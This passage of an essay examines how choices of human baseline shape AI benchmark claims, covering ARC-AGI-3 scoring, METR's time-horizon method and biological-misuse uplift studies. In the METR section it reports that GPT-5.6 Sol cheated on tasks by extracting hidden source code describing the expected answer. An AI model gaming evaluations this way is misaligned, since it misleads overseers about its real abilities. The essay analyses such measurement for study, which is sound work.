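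That is far less than the 39-point jump in the invented example. AI scores probably changed so little because the systems were completing almost nothing in April, and a level that scores zero still scores zero under a new baseline. The foundation's figure is therefore a poor guide to how much the rule would affect a system in the middle of the range. The half-point change for people is surprisingly small, since the median player had previously been measured against somebody faster.

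The way the foundation picks the median may be part of the explanation. It ranks only the players who completed the level and, if their number is even, takes the slower of the middle two. When only two or three people complete a level, the median player is therefore also the second-best. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people completed the final level, which carries the most weight, so the old and new rules give the same baseline for that level.

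The published launch scores also changed. The Decoder reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. The April version of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists Gemini at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Opus at 0.50%. A more lenient baseline can't lower a score, and GPT-5.4's score fell, so something besides the new rule must have changed too.

### "100% solvable" and 42% solved

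ARC-AGI-3 includes a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished all its levels on their first attempt. ARC Prize tested 458 people in San Francisco and published the results for the 25 public games. Its table adds up to 342 plays, of which 145 (42%) were complete solutions. If every game counts equally, the figure rises to 45%, because one game with a low success rate had 54 players and so lowers the overall rate more than other games do.

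The games vary widely in difficulty. All ten players finished the easiest one, while only 2 of 14 and 2 of 12 finished the two hardest. In 15 of the 25 games, more than half the players failed to finish. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult than these 25 for both people and machines. All the games are "100% solvable by humans" in the sense that some people succeeded at each one.

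The "median human" is also a stronger player than the name suggests, because the ranking excludes people who gave up. On the last level of the game that 2 of 12 people finished, the baseline is the slower of those two. Ranking GPT-4 only against people who passed the bar exam similarly lowered its percentile. A median over everyone who tried would often be undefined, because the typical player never completed the level.

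In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* applied the foundation's formula to the official game logs and estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but 48% is plausible because 42% of plays were complete and many others earned partial credit. A pseudonymous forum post, *momom2's shortform*, had earlier estimated a range of 40% to 80% from the paper's graphs.

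### Did the scoring create the gap?

At launch the foundation reported that humans could solve 100% of the games and that the best AI systems scored below 1%. The human figure counts games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is a squared measure of efficiency. The Decoder warned that the two were not on the same scale, and momom2 called the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had tuned the analysis to get a striking result. On this view, the selection rule guarantees a high human score, the squaring and the heavy weight on late levels penalize worse-than-human performance, and the cap gives no credit for doing better than humans.

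The designers reply that efficiency is what they mean by intelligence. Since 2019 Chollet has defined intelligence as how efficiently somebody acquires new skills, so a system that finds the answer only after trying everything has not shown much of it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that a linear score is too generous to such a system, because one that needs twice as many actions as a person would still get 50%. It concedes that efficiency could also be measured in time, computing power or risk, and calls the decision to reduce all of these to a count of actions "opinionated".

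Squaring made the gap between AI systems and the average tester look larger in the March 2026 launch results, but the average tester would have been far ahead without it. To save money, the foundation stops a run when the system has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Any level that a system completed therefore scored at least (1/5)², or 4%. Without squaring, it would have scored at least 20%, so dropping the square could raise the total no more than fivefold. Claude Opus 4.6 would have gone from 0.5% to at most 2.5%. Even with full credit for every completed level, however slow, it could not have exceeded 12.5%.

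The calculation leaves out levels that a system might have completed with more time. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more generous limits on actions and time raised the score of one configuration of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 47% to 52% on the public games. That effect is modest, but larger than the "negligible" one the foundation expected.

Memory affected scores much more. The foundation's original set-up deleted a model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI switched on two general settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The foundation worried that developers would build aids tailored to particular games. One such aid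 raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI uses its two settings in its ordinary products, so they are not tailored in this way.

### The scores at the end of 2026

The foundation now reports results under both conditions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in September 2026 when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning. With notes only, whether GPT-6 Astra outperforms humans depends on the baseline. Its score is well below the 100% that represents the median successful player but above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester, and the model achieved it on harder games.

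With its reasoning preserved, the model scores at or near the top on either baseline. At its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Using the second-best human as the baseline again would probably not change much, because a system that needs half as many actions as the median player also beats the second-best player wherever that player needed more than half the median. In the invented example, the second-best human needed 10 actions and the median human needed 16, so a system that needed 8 would beat both.

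By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The choice of human baseline hardly matters for these models. It does matter for some others, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose 72.44% is above the estimated score of the average tester but below the official baseline. ARC Prize says a score of 100% means matching or beating the median human on every level, but this has not been strictly true since the cap rose to 115%. In a five-level game, a system that earns the maximum on the first four levels can take almost 20% more actions than the median human on the fifth and still score 100%.

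People would still come out ahead if the comparison counted money instead of moves. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one solved. At the 42% success rate on the public games, that comes to about $35 per solved game. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or about $342 each. The semi-private games are harder, but the selection rule requires that at least two people in ten finish them, and even at that rate a human solution would cost about $69.

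## METR's time horizons: which success rate and which human workers

ARC-AGI-3 compares AI systems with people by the number of moves they need. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses hours of human work instead. Its chart of "time horizons" shows how long a software task each new model can complete, and is one of the best-known pieces of evidence about how fast AI is progressing. In March 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, meaning that it expects the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. This doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

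### From human working time to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. They range from a few seconds of work, such as picking out which of four files is a script, to a working day or more, such as rewriting a slow program to run on a graphics chip. METR staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks. For most of the others, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who averaged about five years of experience.

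METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the length is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically had about four human attempts per task. For 29% of the 228 tasks in a later version, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's estimate.

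The AI system then attempts each task several times with the same instructions and tools, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task, the predicted success rate is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the length at which the system succeeds half the time and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

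horizon at success rate *p* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

METR's time horizon is a form of normalization. It converts a model's passes and fails into hours of human work, which most people find easier to picture than a percentage on a benchmark. The result depends on the success rate METR requires and on the people it timed.

### Fifty, eighty or ninety-nine per cent

A curve with *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.6 is close to the one METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was about 70 minutes.

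| Required success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 98% | 66 seconds |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

The same system can have a time horizon of a day and a half of work or 20 seconds, depending on the required success rate.

The right success rate depends on how bad a failure would be. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to brief the system and check its answer, and does the 12-hour task by hand if the answer is wrong. Delegating saves time on average if the system succeeds more than one time in 12, so 50% is more than enough. But if nobody checks the answer, and a failure does 49 times as much harm as a success does good, delegating does more good than harm only above 98%. This is the same weighing of errors as in the argument from inductive risk. One of the method's authors, writing for METR, agrees that some tasks are worth automating only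 at success rates of 98% or more.

METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates but not at 99%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks. The tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on, and the result would be much more sensitive to broken tasks and to choices of method. A METR author estimates that it would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98%, so every model would get a 99% horizon of zero.

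These are good reasons not to publish the number, but they don't make 50% the right standard for someone who needs a 99% success rate. The 20-second figure in the table is itself an extrapolation. The curve has only two parameters, so a system's results on long tasks affect the curve's predictions for short ones. Even the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% one.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some than on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell these groups apart in advance would get much better than 50% reliability on the tasks they delegated.

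The choice of success rate hardly affects the measured speed of progress. In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. But the choice greatly affects the length of the horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons overall. If horizons double every seven months, a fivefold difference delays any milestone, such as a month-long task, by about 16 months.

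Changing the success rate can also erase the difference between two models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, more than twice GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, but their fitted curves gave both models an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes. Opus 4.5 did better on long tasks but was less dependable on short ones, so a buyer who needed 80% reliability would have had little reason to prefer it.

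### Contractors and maintainers

METR also tried its method on real work, using a handful of open issues from one of its own code repositories. For four of them, it could compare how long its contractors took with how long the maintainers, the staff who look after that code, took. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before METR could use it. Overall, the contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long.

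The contractors were skilled but didn't know the code, and some had to look up what a tool was for. The three AI models that METR tested on the same issues did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and worse than expected from the maintainers' times. No model succeeded in about 30 attempts at the issue that maintainers found simplest, which involved writing comments in ten files.

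If the same ratios held on METR's main tasks, a 12-hour horizon would equal between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. The true difference is probably smaller, because METR designed its main tasks to need little background knowledge, whereas the repository issues were ordinary work. METR says a 2-hour task is best understood as one a new hire or a freelancer could do in 2 hours.

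Some critics think METR compared AI with the wrong people. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that most software development depends on knowing the project, so forecasts of when programming jobs will be automated should compare AI with people who have that knowledge. That argument is sound for jobs, but the contractors' times are more useful to a small firm with no programmers that would otherwise hire a freelancer. They are also more useful to someone worried about an AI system that breaks into computers it has never seen before, since a human attacker would also start without inside knowledge. Both groups are defensible reference populations, and choosing between them is a value choice as long as the label identifies the group used, which "tasks that take humans 12 hours" does not.

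Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and calls the human times worthless. METR recruited its contractors mainly through its employees' professional network, and only a few people attempted each task. It paid them by the hour, so a slow worker earned more, although it gave bonuses for success and for the fastest time. Defenders of the chart reply that if all the human times are too long by the same factor, the horizons are too long but the doubling time is still right. Witkin answers that the factor is probably not constant. He expects experts to save the most time on long tasks, in which case AI progress has been slower than the chart shows.

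The limited evidence supports him on the first point but not the second. In the repository test, the contractors took 14 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on the 5-minute issues, but less than 6 times as long on the 20-minute one. METR found a similar pattern in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. METR's contractors averaged about 33 minutes on four problems rated at under 15 minutes, compared with an assumed 4 minutes. On two problems rated at one to four hours, they took about as long as estimated. When METR calculated horizons from the estimates, the horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 104 days on its own tasks over the same period. Measuring in maintainers' time might therefore make progress look faster. This rests on only ten tasks, and SWE-bench Verified also differs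 from METR's own tasks in other ways.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, provides a broader check. If all the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the trend as well as the horizons.

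### What happens to the people who fail

METR's contractors succeeded in 286 of 454 attempts on the tasks longer than about a minute. METR drops the 168 failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. It explains that working out how human success depends on time would need many more attempts per task, and that many of the failures seemed to have little to do with difficulty. Some people lacked the expertise for their task, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps from boredom or an interruption.

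Leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter and therefore makes AI look weaker. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 8 hours, and a third gives up after 8. METR would record 4 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. Counting the third person as needing at least 8 hours would raise that mean to at least 5. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts raises AI horizons by 28% to 47%, so leaving them out works in the opposite direction from Witkin's complaints. Using an arithmetic mean instead would add about 25% to the human times. It is arguably the better choice for an employer who pays by the hour, since it gives the expected bill.

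METR also used its method to measure the contractors' own time horizon, this time counting their failures. It expected a horizon of around 8 hours, because the contractors were paid for up to 8 hours per task, but the result was about 1.5 hours. On that measure, GPT-5 had overtaken experienced professionals by August 2025.

METR considers the figure artificially low because its pay scheme rewarded contractors for guessing quickly or giving up early and moving on to a task where they expected to earn more. This explanation is plausible and fits the high number of unexplained failures, but nobody knows how well the same people would have done with better incentives. For now, the horizon compares an AI system's successes and failures with human times from successes only. The "median human" in ARC-AGI-3 has the same problem, since it leaves out players who never finished.

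### Matching human reliability

People also succeed at fewer than 80% of long tasks, so requiring a fixed success rate may hold AI to a higher standard than the workers it might replace. An analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026 proposed using the measured human success rate instead. The horizon would then be the length of the longest task on which the AI system is at least as reliable as METR's contractors.

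To calculate it, write the log-odds of success as α + β log₂ *t*, with *t* in minutes and β now negative, and find where the AI and human lines cross:

log₂(horizon) = (α_human − α_AI) / (β_AI − β_human).

For the contractors, α is 2.55 and β is −0.39. For GPT-5, they are 4.1 and −0.58. The lines cross at 269 minutes (about four and a half hours), where both succeed only about 36% of the time. GPT-5 was more reliable than the contractors on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones.

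AI progress looks much faster on this measure. The horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 7 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. After METR published its results for Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on this measure jumped to 444 billion minutes, about 845,000 years.

The jump comes from dividing by a number close to zero. Opus 4.5's slope was −0.40 and the contractors' was −0.38 (the figure above differs because of rounding), so the two lines were almost parallel. If the gap between the slopes had been 0.04 instead of 0.02, the horizon would have been about 666,000 minutes, or 15 months, which is the square root of 444 billion minutes expressed as a number. The LessWrong author warns against taking the 444 billion seriously, because small errors in the estimates change it enormously and because both humans and AI would almost never succeed at such long tasks. No task in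 METR's suite is longer than about 30 hours. The author takes the result as a sign that Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's contractors on tasks of any practical length, and that METR needs better human baselines.

The author also tested a hypothetical stronger baseline. METR's data imply that contractors succeed at about 22% of 16-hour tasks, and the stronger baseline assumes that properly motivated people would succeed at 50%.

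| Human baseline | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's contractors (22% on 16-hour tasks) | 440 minutes | 444 billion minutes |
| Hypothetical stronger group (50% on 16-hour tasks) | 39.4 minutes | 35.9 minutes |

The stronger baseline cuts Opus 4.5's horizon to about half an hour. It also reverses the ranking, because the comparison now depends on short tasks, where Opus 4.5 does relatively poorly.

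Choosing between a fixed success rate and the human success rate is a value choice. A hospital that needs software to work 99% of the time isn't helped by knowing that people would have failed too, but a company deciding whether to replace contractors does care how often contractors fail. Whether motivated people would succeed at 22% or 50% of 16-hour tasks is a factual question that METR could answer by paying people differently and timing them again. The human-relative horizon currently depends on the answer far more than METR's own horizon does, which is a good reason not to use the new measure for headlines.

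### Which disputes more data could settle

In a March 2026 sensitivity analysis, METR recalculated the horizons under other reasonable assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon changed the most because the model could already do many of the longest tasks, which left little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
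|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Correct for noise in the human times | About 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |

If "a day's work" means a horizon above 8 hours, Opus 4.6 can do a day's work according to the first row but not the last two. The conclusion reverses, but most of these changes have little to do with values.

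The shape of the curve is a statistical question. METR's curve assumes that success on very short tasks is almost certain, yet models sometimes fail at something trivial. Fitting those failures flattens the curve, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. As a result, doing better on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Analysts can choose between curves by checking which best predicts results left out of the fit. In METR's test, a version with the same slope for every model did best.

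Nguyen and Fithian improved on that version by allowing a curved relation between human time and difficulty. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

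Noise in the human times is also an empirical problem, which more human attempts would reduce. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the best models' horizons. METR stresses that its correction is uncertain and could not rule out a reduction in those horizons of anywhere from nothing to 60%.

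One change in the March results corrected a plain mistake, which nobody at METR defended once they noticed its effect. METR's software had included a penalty that made the curves too flat, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Whether to use only private tasks depends partly on facts and partly on values. About 15% of the tasks are public, and a model that had seen their solutions in training would have an unfair advantage. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the relevant ones. If so, the usual reason for excluding the public tasks doesn't apply. Excluding them also reduces the weight of AI research in the score, because they include all five tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. Someone worried about AI speeding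 up its own development would want to keep those tasks, but they might not matter to someone hiring a general programmer.

METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens Opus 4.6's horizon tenfold, a larger effect than any of the statistical changes in the table.

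### Longer tasks, cheating and judgement

Some models have since become too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR said its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. An employer would count them as failures because the work isn't done. A security evaluator might see the same behaviour as evidence of a dangerous skill and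 worry that scoring it as a failure understates what the model can do.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the choice of human workers matters less for forecasts than it used to. If experienced maintainers were 18 times as fast as the people METR timed, AI would reach any given horizon about 15 months later when measured in maintainers' hours. At the old doubling time of seven months, the delay would be about 29 months.

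The update also includes work that a program cannot mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore describes tasks with a clear right answer, and a research manager who mostly needs good judgement would learn more from the models' failure to design useful evaluations than from the horizon.

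## Biological misuse tests: comparison with experts or with novices

METR's time horizon describes work that an AI system does by itself. For the risk that somebody will use AI to make a biological weapon, a more direct measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. NAAIMES (2026), best-practice guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, describes uplift as an improvement over a "status quo" such as the internet.

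Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so developers often give the model a written test instead and compare its score with that of human experts. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, estimated that automatically graded tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The models of 2025 already looked worrying when compared with experts, but in the largest laboratory trial, novices who used those models completed the work no more often than novices who had only the internet.

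### The model against expert virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology experiments. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Virologists who averaged almost six years of research experience wrote more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search.

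The human baseline came from virologists, who answered questions in their declared specialties and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the leading model in spring 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, which put it at the 81st percentile.

Experts scored so low in their own fields partly because the recommended scoring gives credit only for picking out every correct statement in a list. The answer key is also the consensus of a few virologists, so an expert who disagrees with them loses the mark. SecureBio interprets the results to mean that leading models are surprisingly good at identifying what experts collectively think.

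Question format also affected the results developers reported. OpenAI's report on o3 used an easier version in which each question has a single right answer, and o3 tied with an earlier model, o1, at 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% on the recommended version, so the easier version did not show the improvement. The 59% score is not comparable to the experts' 22.1%, because the experts took the harder version.

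Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out expert scores and compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which made the results look like routine progress. When the same review added expert scores from other publications, Gemini came out ahead on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (The virology comparison mixed the two formats, which flatters the model.)

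Comparison with experts has since become less informative, because the newest models all do well. In April 2026 SecureBio ran its tests of biological knowledge on pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which exceeded all the expert scores.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave similar tests to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using the internet alone. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one coding or long-form task under one of the two conditions. The AI users could consult several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

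People with AI did better on seven of the eight tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for people with only the internet. On the eighth test, everyone received the key scientific paper in advance, and the internet-only group scored 58.2% compared with 53.4% for the AI group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI may have helped less on this test because participants didn't have to find the right source, which was the hard part.

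Zhang and colleagues summarize the overall effect as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). It is larger than the ratio of the success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. If accuracy had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would mean a rise to 81%, a factor of only 1.6.

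Four of the tests also had expert scores, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7% and experts 22.2%. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, which was better than people with only the internet but worse than the experts, who scored 32.5%. The choice of comparison group therefore reverses the result on that test.

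The lead of novices with AI over experts is less reliable than their lead over the internet-only group. Experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks, and the AI users' scores on most tests improved as they kept working. The comparison can therefore show that novices with AI reached the level of unaided experts who had little time, but not that AI removes the advantage of expertise.

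The internet-only group's 5.1% is also low partly because SecureBio had removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. Removing them makes the uplift look larger than it would on a random sample of virology problems. A defender of the test could reply that problems with easily found answers don't hold an attacker back.

Novices using the models also scored lower than the models did alone. On the virology test, o3 scored 43.8%, while AI-assisted novices scored 27.7%. The model's own score is therefore a poor estimate of what an untrained user will achieve with it, even on a written test.

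### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the advantage carries over to physical work. The study recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus AI (77). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

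The main measure, which the team registered before the trial began, was how many people completed all three core tasks.

| Measure | Internet only | With AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | Ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | *P* = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | *P* = 0.025 |
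| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | Ratio 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

Only nine people finished, so the first row is weak evidence either way. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates it observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The interval is compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting completions to a quarter to AI multiplying them by two and a half.

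Other measures favour the AI group, which did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant when all participants were counted. Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who had got through was larger in the AI group. The AI group was therefore ahead on partial progress, in what was an exploratory analysis, despite being slightly behind on final completions. Which measure matters more depends on the threat. An attacker with eight weeks needs a finished product, while one with two years might need only to get past the early obstacles.

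The two rows on growing cells differ only in which participants they include. *P* is the probability of a gap at least this large in AI's favour if AI made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when *P* is below 0.05. The effect is significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but not among all 153. Researchers usually include everyone, because dropping people can undo the balance that random assignment creates. But someone worried about determined attackers has a reason to look at the participants who kept attending.

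After the trial, but before the analysts knew who had used AI, the team also cut the amount of virus needed to pass one core task to a fifth of the original requirement, because of constraints in the experiment. This is a reasonable correction, since nobody could tell which group it would favour, but the 5.2% and 6.6% depend on a pass mark set after the trial.

### What else differs between the studies

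The studies differ in too many ways besides the comparison group to show that AI looks dangerous when compared with experts and harmless when compared with novices.

| | Virology test | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was tested | AI models alone | Novices with AI | Novices with AI |
| Reference population | Expert virologists | Novices with internet; experts on four tests | Novices with internet |
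| Work | Written questions | Written and coding tasks | Physical tasks |
| Time | 15–30 minutes per question for experts | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| AI models | Up to spring 2025 | Mostly first half of 2025 | Mid-2025, with GPT-5 added in August |

Both novice studies compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet, and they used models of about the same generation, so the reference population can't explain the difference between their results. The most likely explanation is the kind of work. Doing well on a written test takes the right information, while laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

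Neither novice study tested the models available in late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. Their participants had a laboratory and supplies. An attacker would have to obtain these, but might have more time and stronger motivation.

### Five times what?

A developer has to decide which of these results call for more safeguards. A model that can't match experts on an easy written test probably can't guide a novice through something harder, so a low score is useful evidence. A high score is harder to interpret, because people using the model may still fail in the laboratory.

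Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy reserves stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons capable of mass harm. Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and it set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of the group that had only the internet. Ho and Berg noticed that this group had scored 25%. Five times that is 125%, so no model could have crossed the threshold if the maximum score was 100%. Anthropic's report did not give the range of possible scores.

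Anthropic switched on the stricter protections anyway, as a precaution, saying it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. It therefore required evidence of safety to leave the protections off. Ho and Berg considered this largely justified, although they did not think the existing tests were strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons.

A "5x" threshold is a multiple of the success rate people achieve without AI. A baseline rate of *b* can grow by a factor of at most 1/*b*, so a rate of 40% can grow at most 2.5 times. A threshold could instead be a difference in percentage points. The table compares the two methods on two invented cases and three results from Zhang and colleagues.

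| Task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hard task | 1% | 5% | 5.0 | 4 points |
| Invented easier task | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 points |
| A coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 points |

In the invented cases, a fivefold threshold flags only the hard task and a 10-point threshold flags only the easier one. The real results reverse in the same way. A fivefold threshold flags the virology test but neither of the others. A threshold of 30 points, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* uses in an invented example, flags the other two but not the virology test. (Some of these results are close enough to the thresholds that a repeat of the study could change them.)

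The ratio suits someone who asks how many times more successful attacks to expect than today, if the number of attempts stays the same. The difference is what matters for counting extra successes. If *n* people attempt a task, and AI raises their success rate from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the expected number of additional successes is

*n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

Among 1,000 people, that is 40 extra successes on the hard task and 200 on the easier one. If a developer publishes both success rates, readers can work out the ratio and the difference, but from "2x" alone they can't tell whether the rate rose from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

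The laboratory trial's results stay below both thresholds. The interval for the ratio has an upper limit of 2.62, far below five, and a standard calculation for the difference in completion rates gives a range from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. But the trial can't rule out a doubling, so a developer that had promised to add safeguards unless it could rule out a twofold uplift would have to add them.

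Evaluators also choose what counts as the "status quo". As free AI models spread and search engines build AI into their results, an internet-only group gets some AI help. A developer can block this help, as Hong and colleagues did, or allow it because attackers now have it too. Allowing it makes sense for judging what one more release adds, but it can hide a cumulative change. If each of four successive models raises the success rate by half over its predecessor, none comes near a fivefold threshold, but together they multiply the rate by about five.

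### OpenAI's 2024 trial

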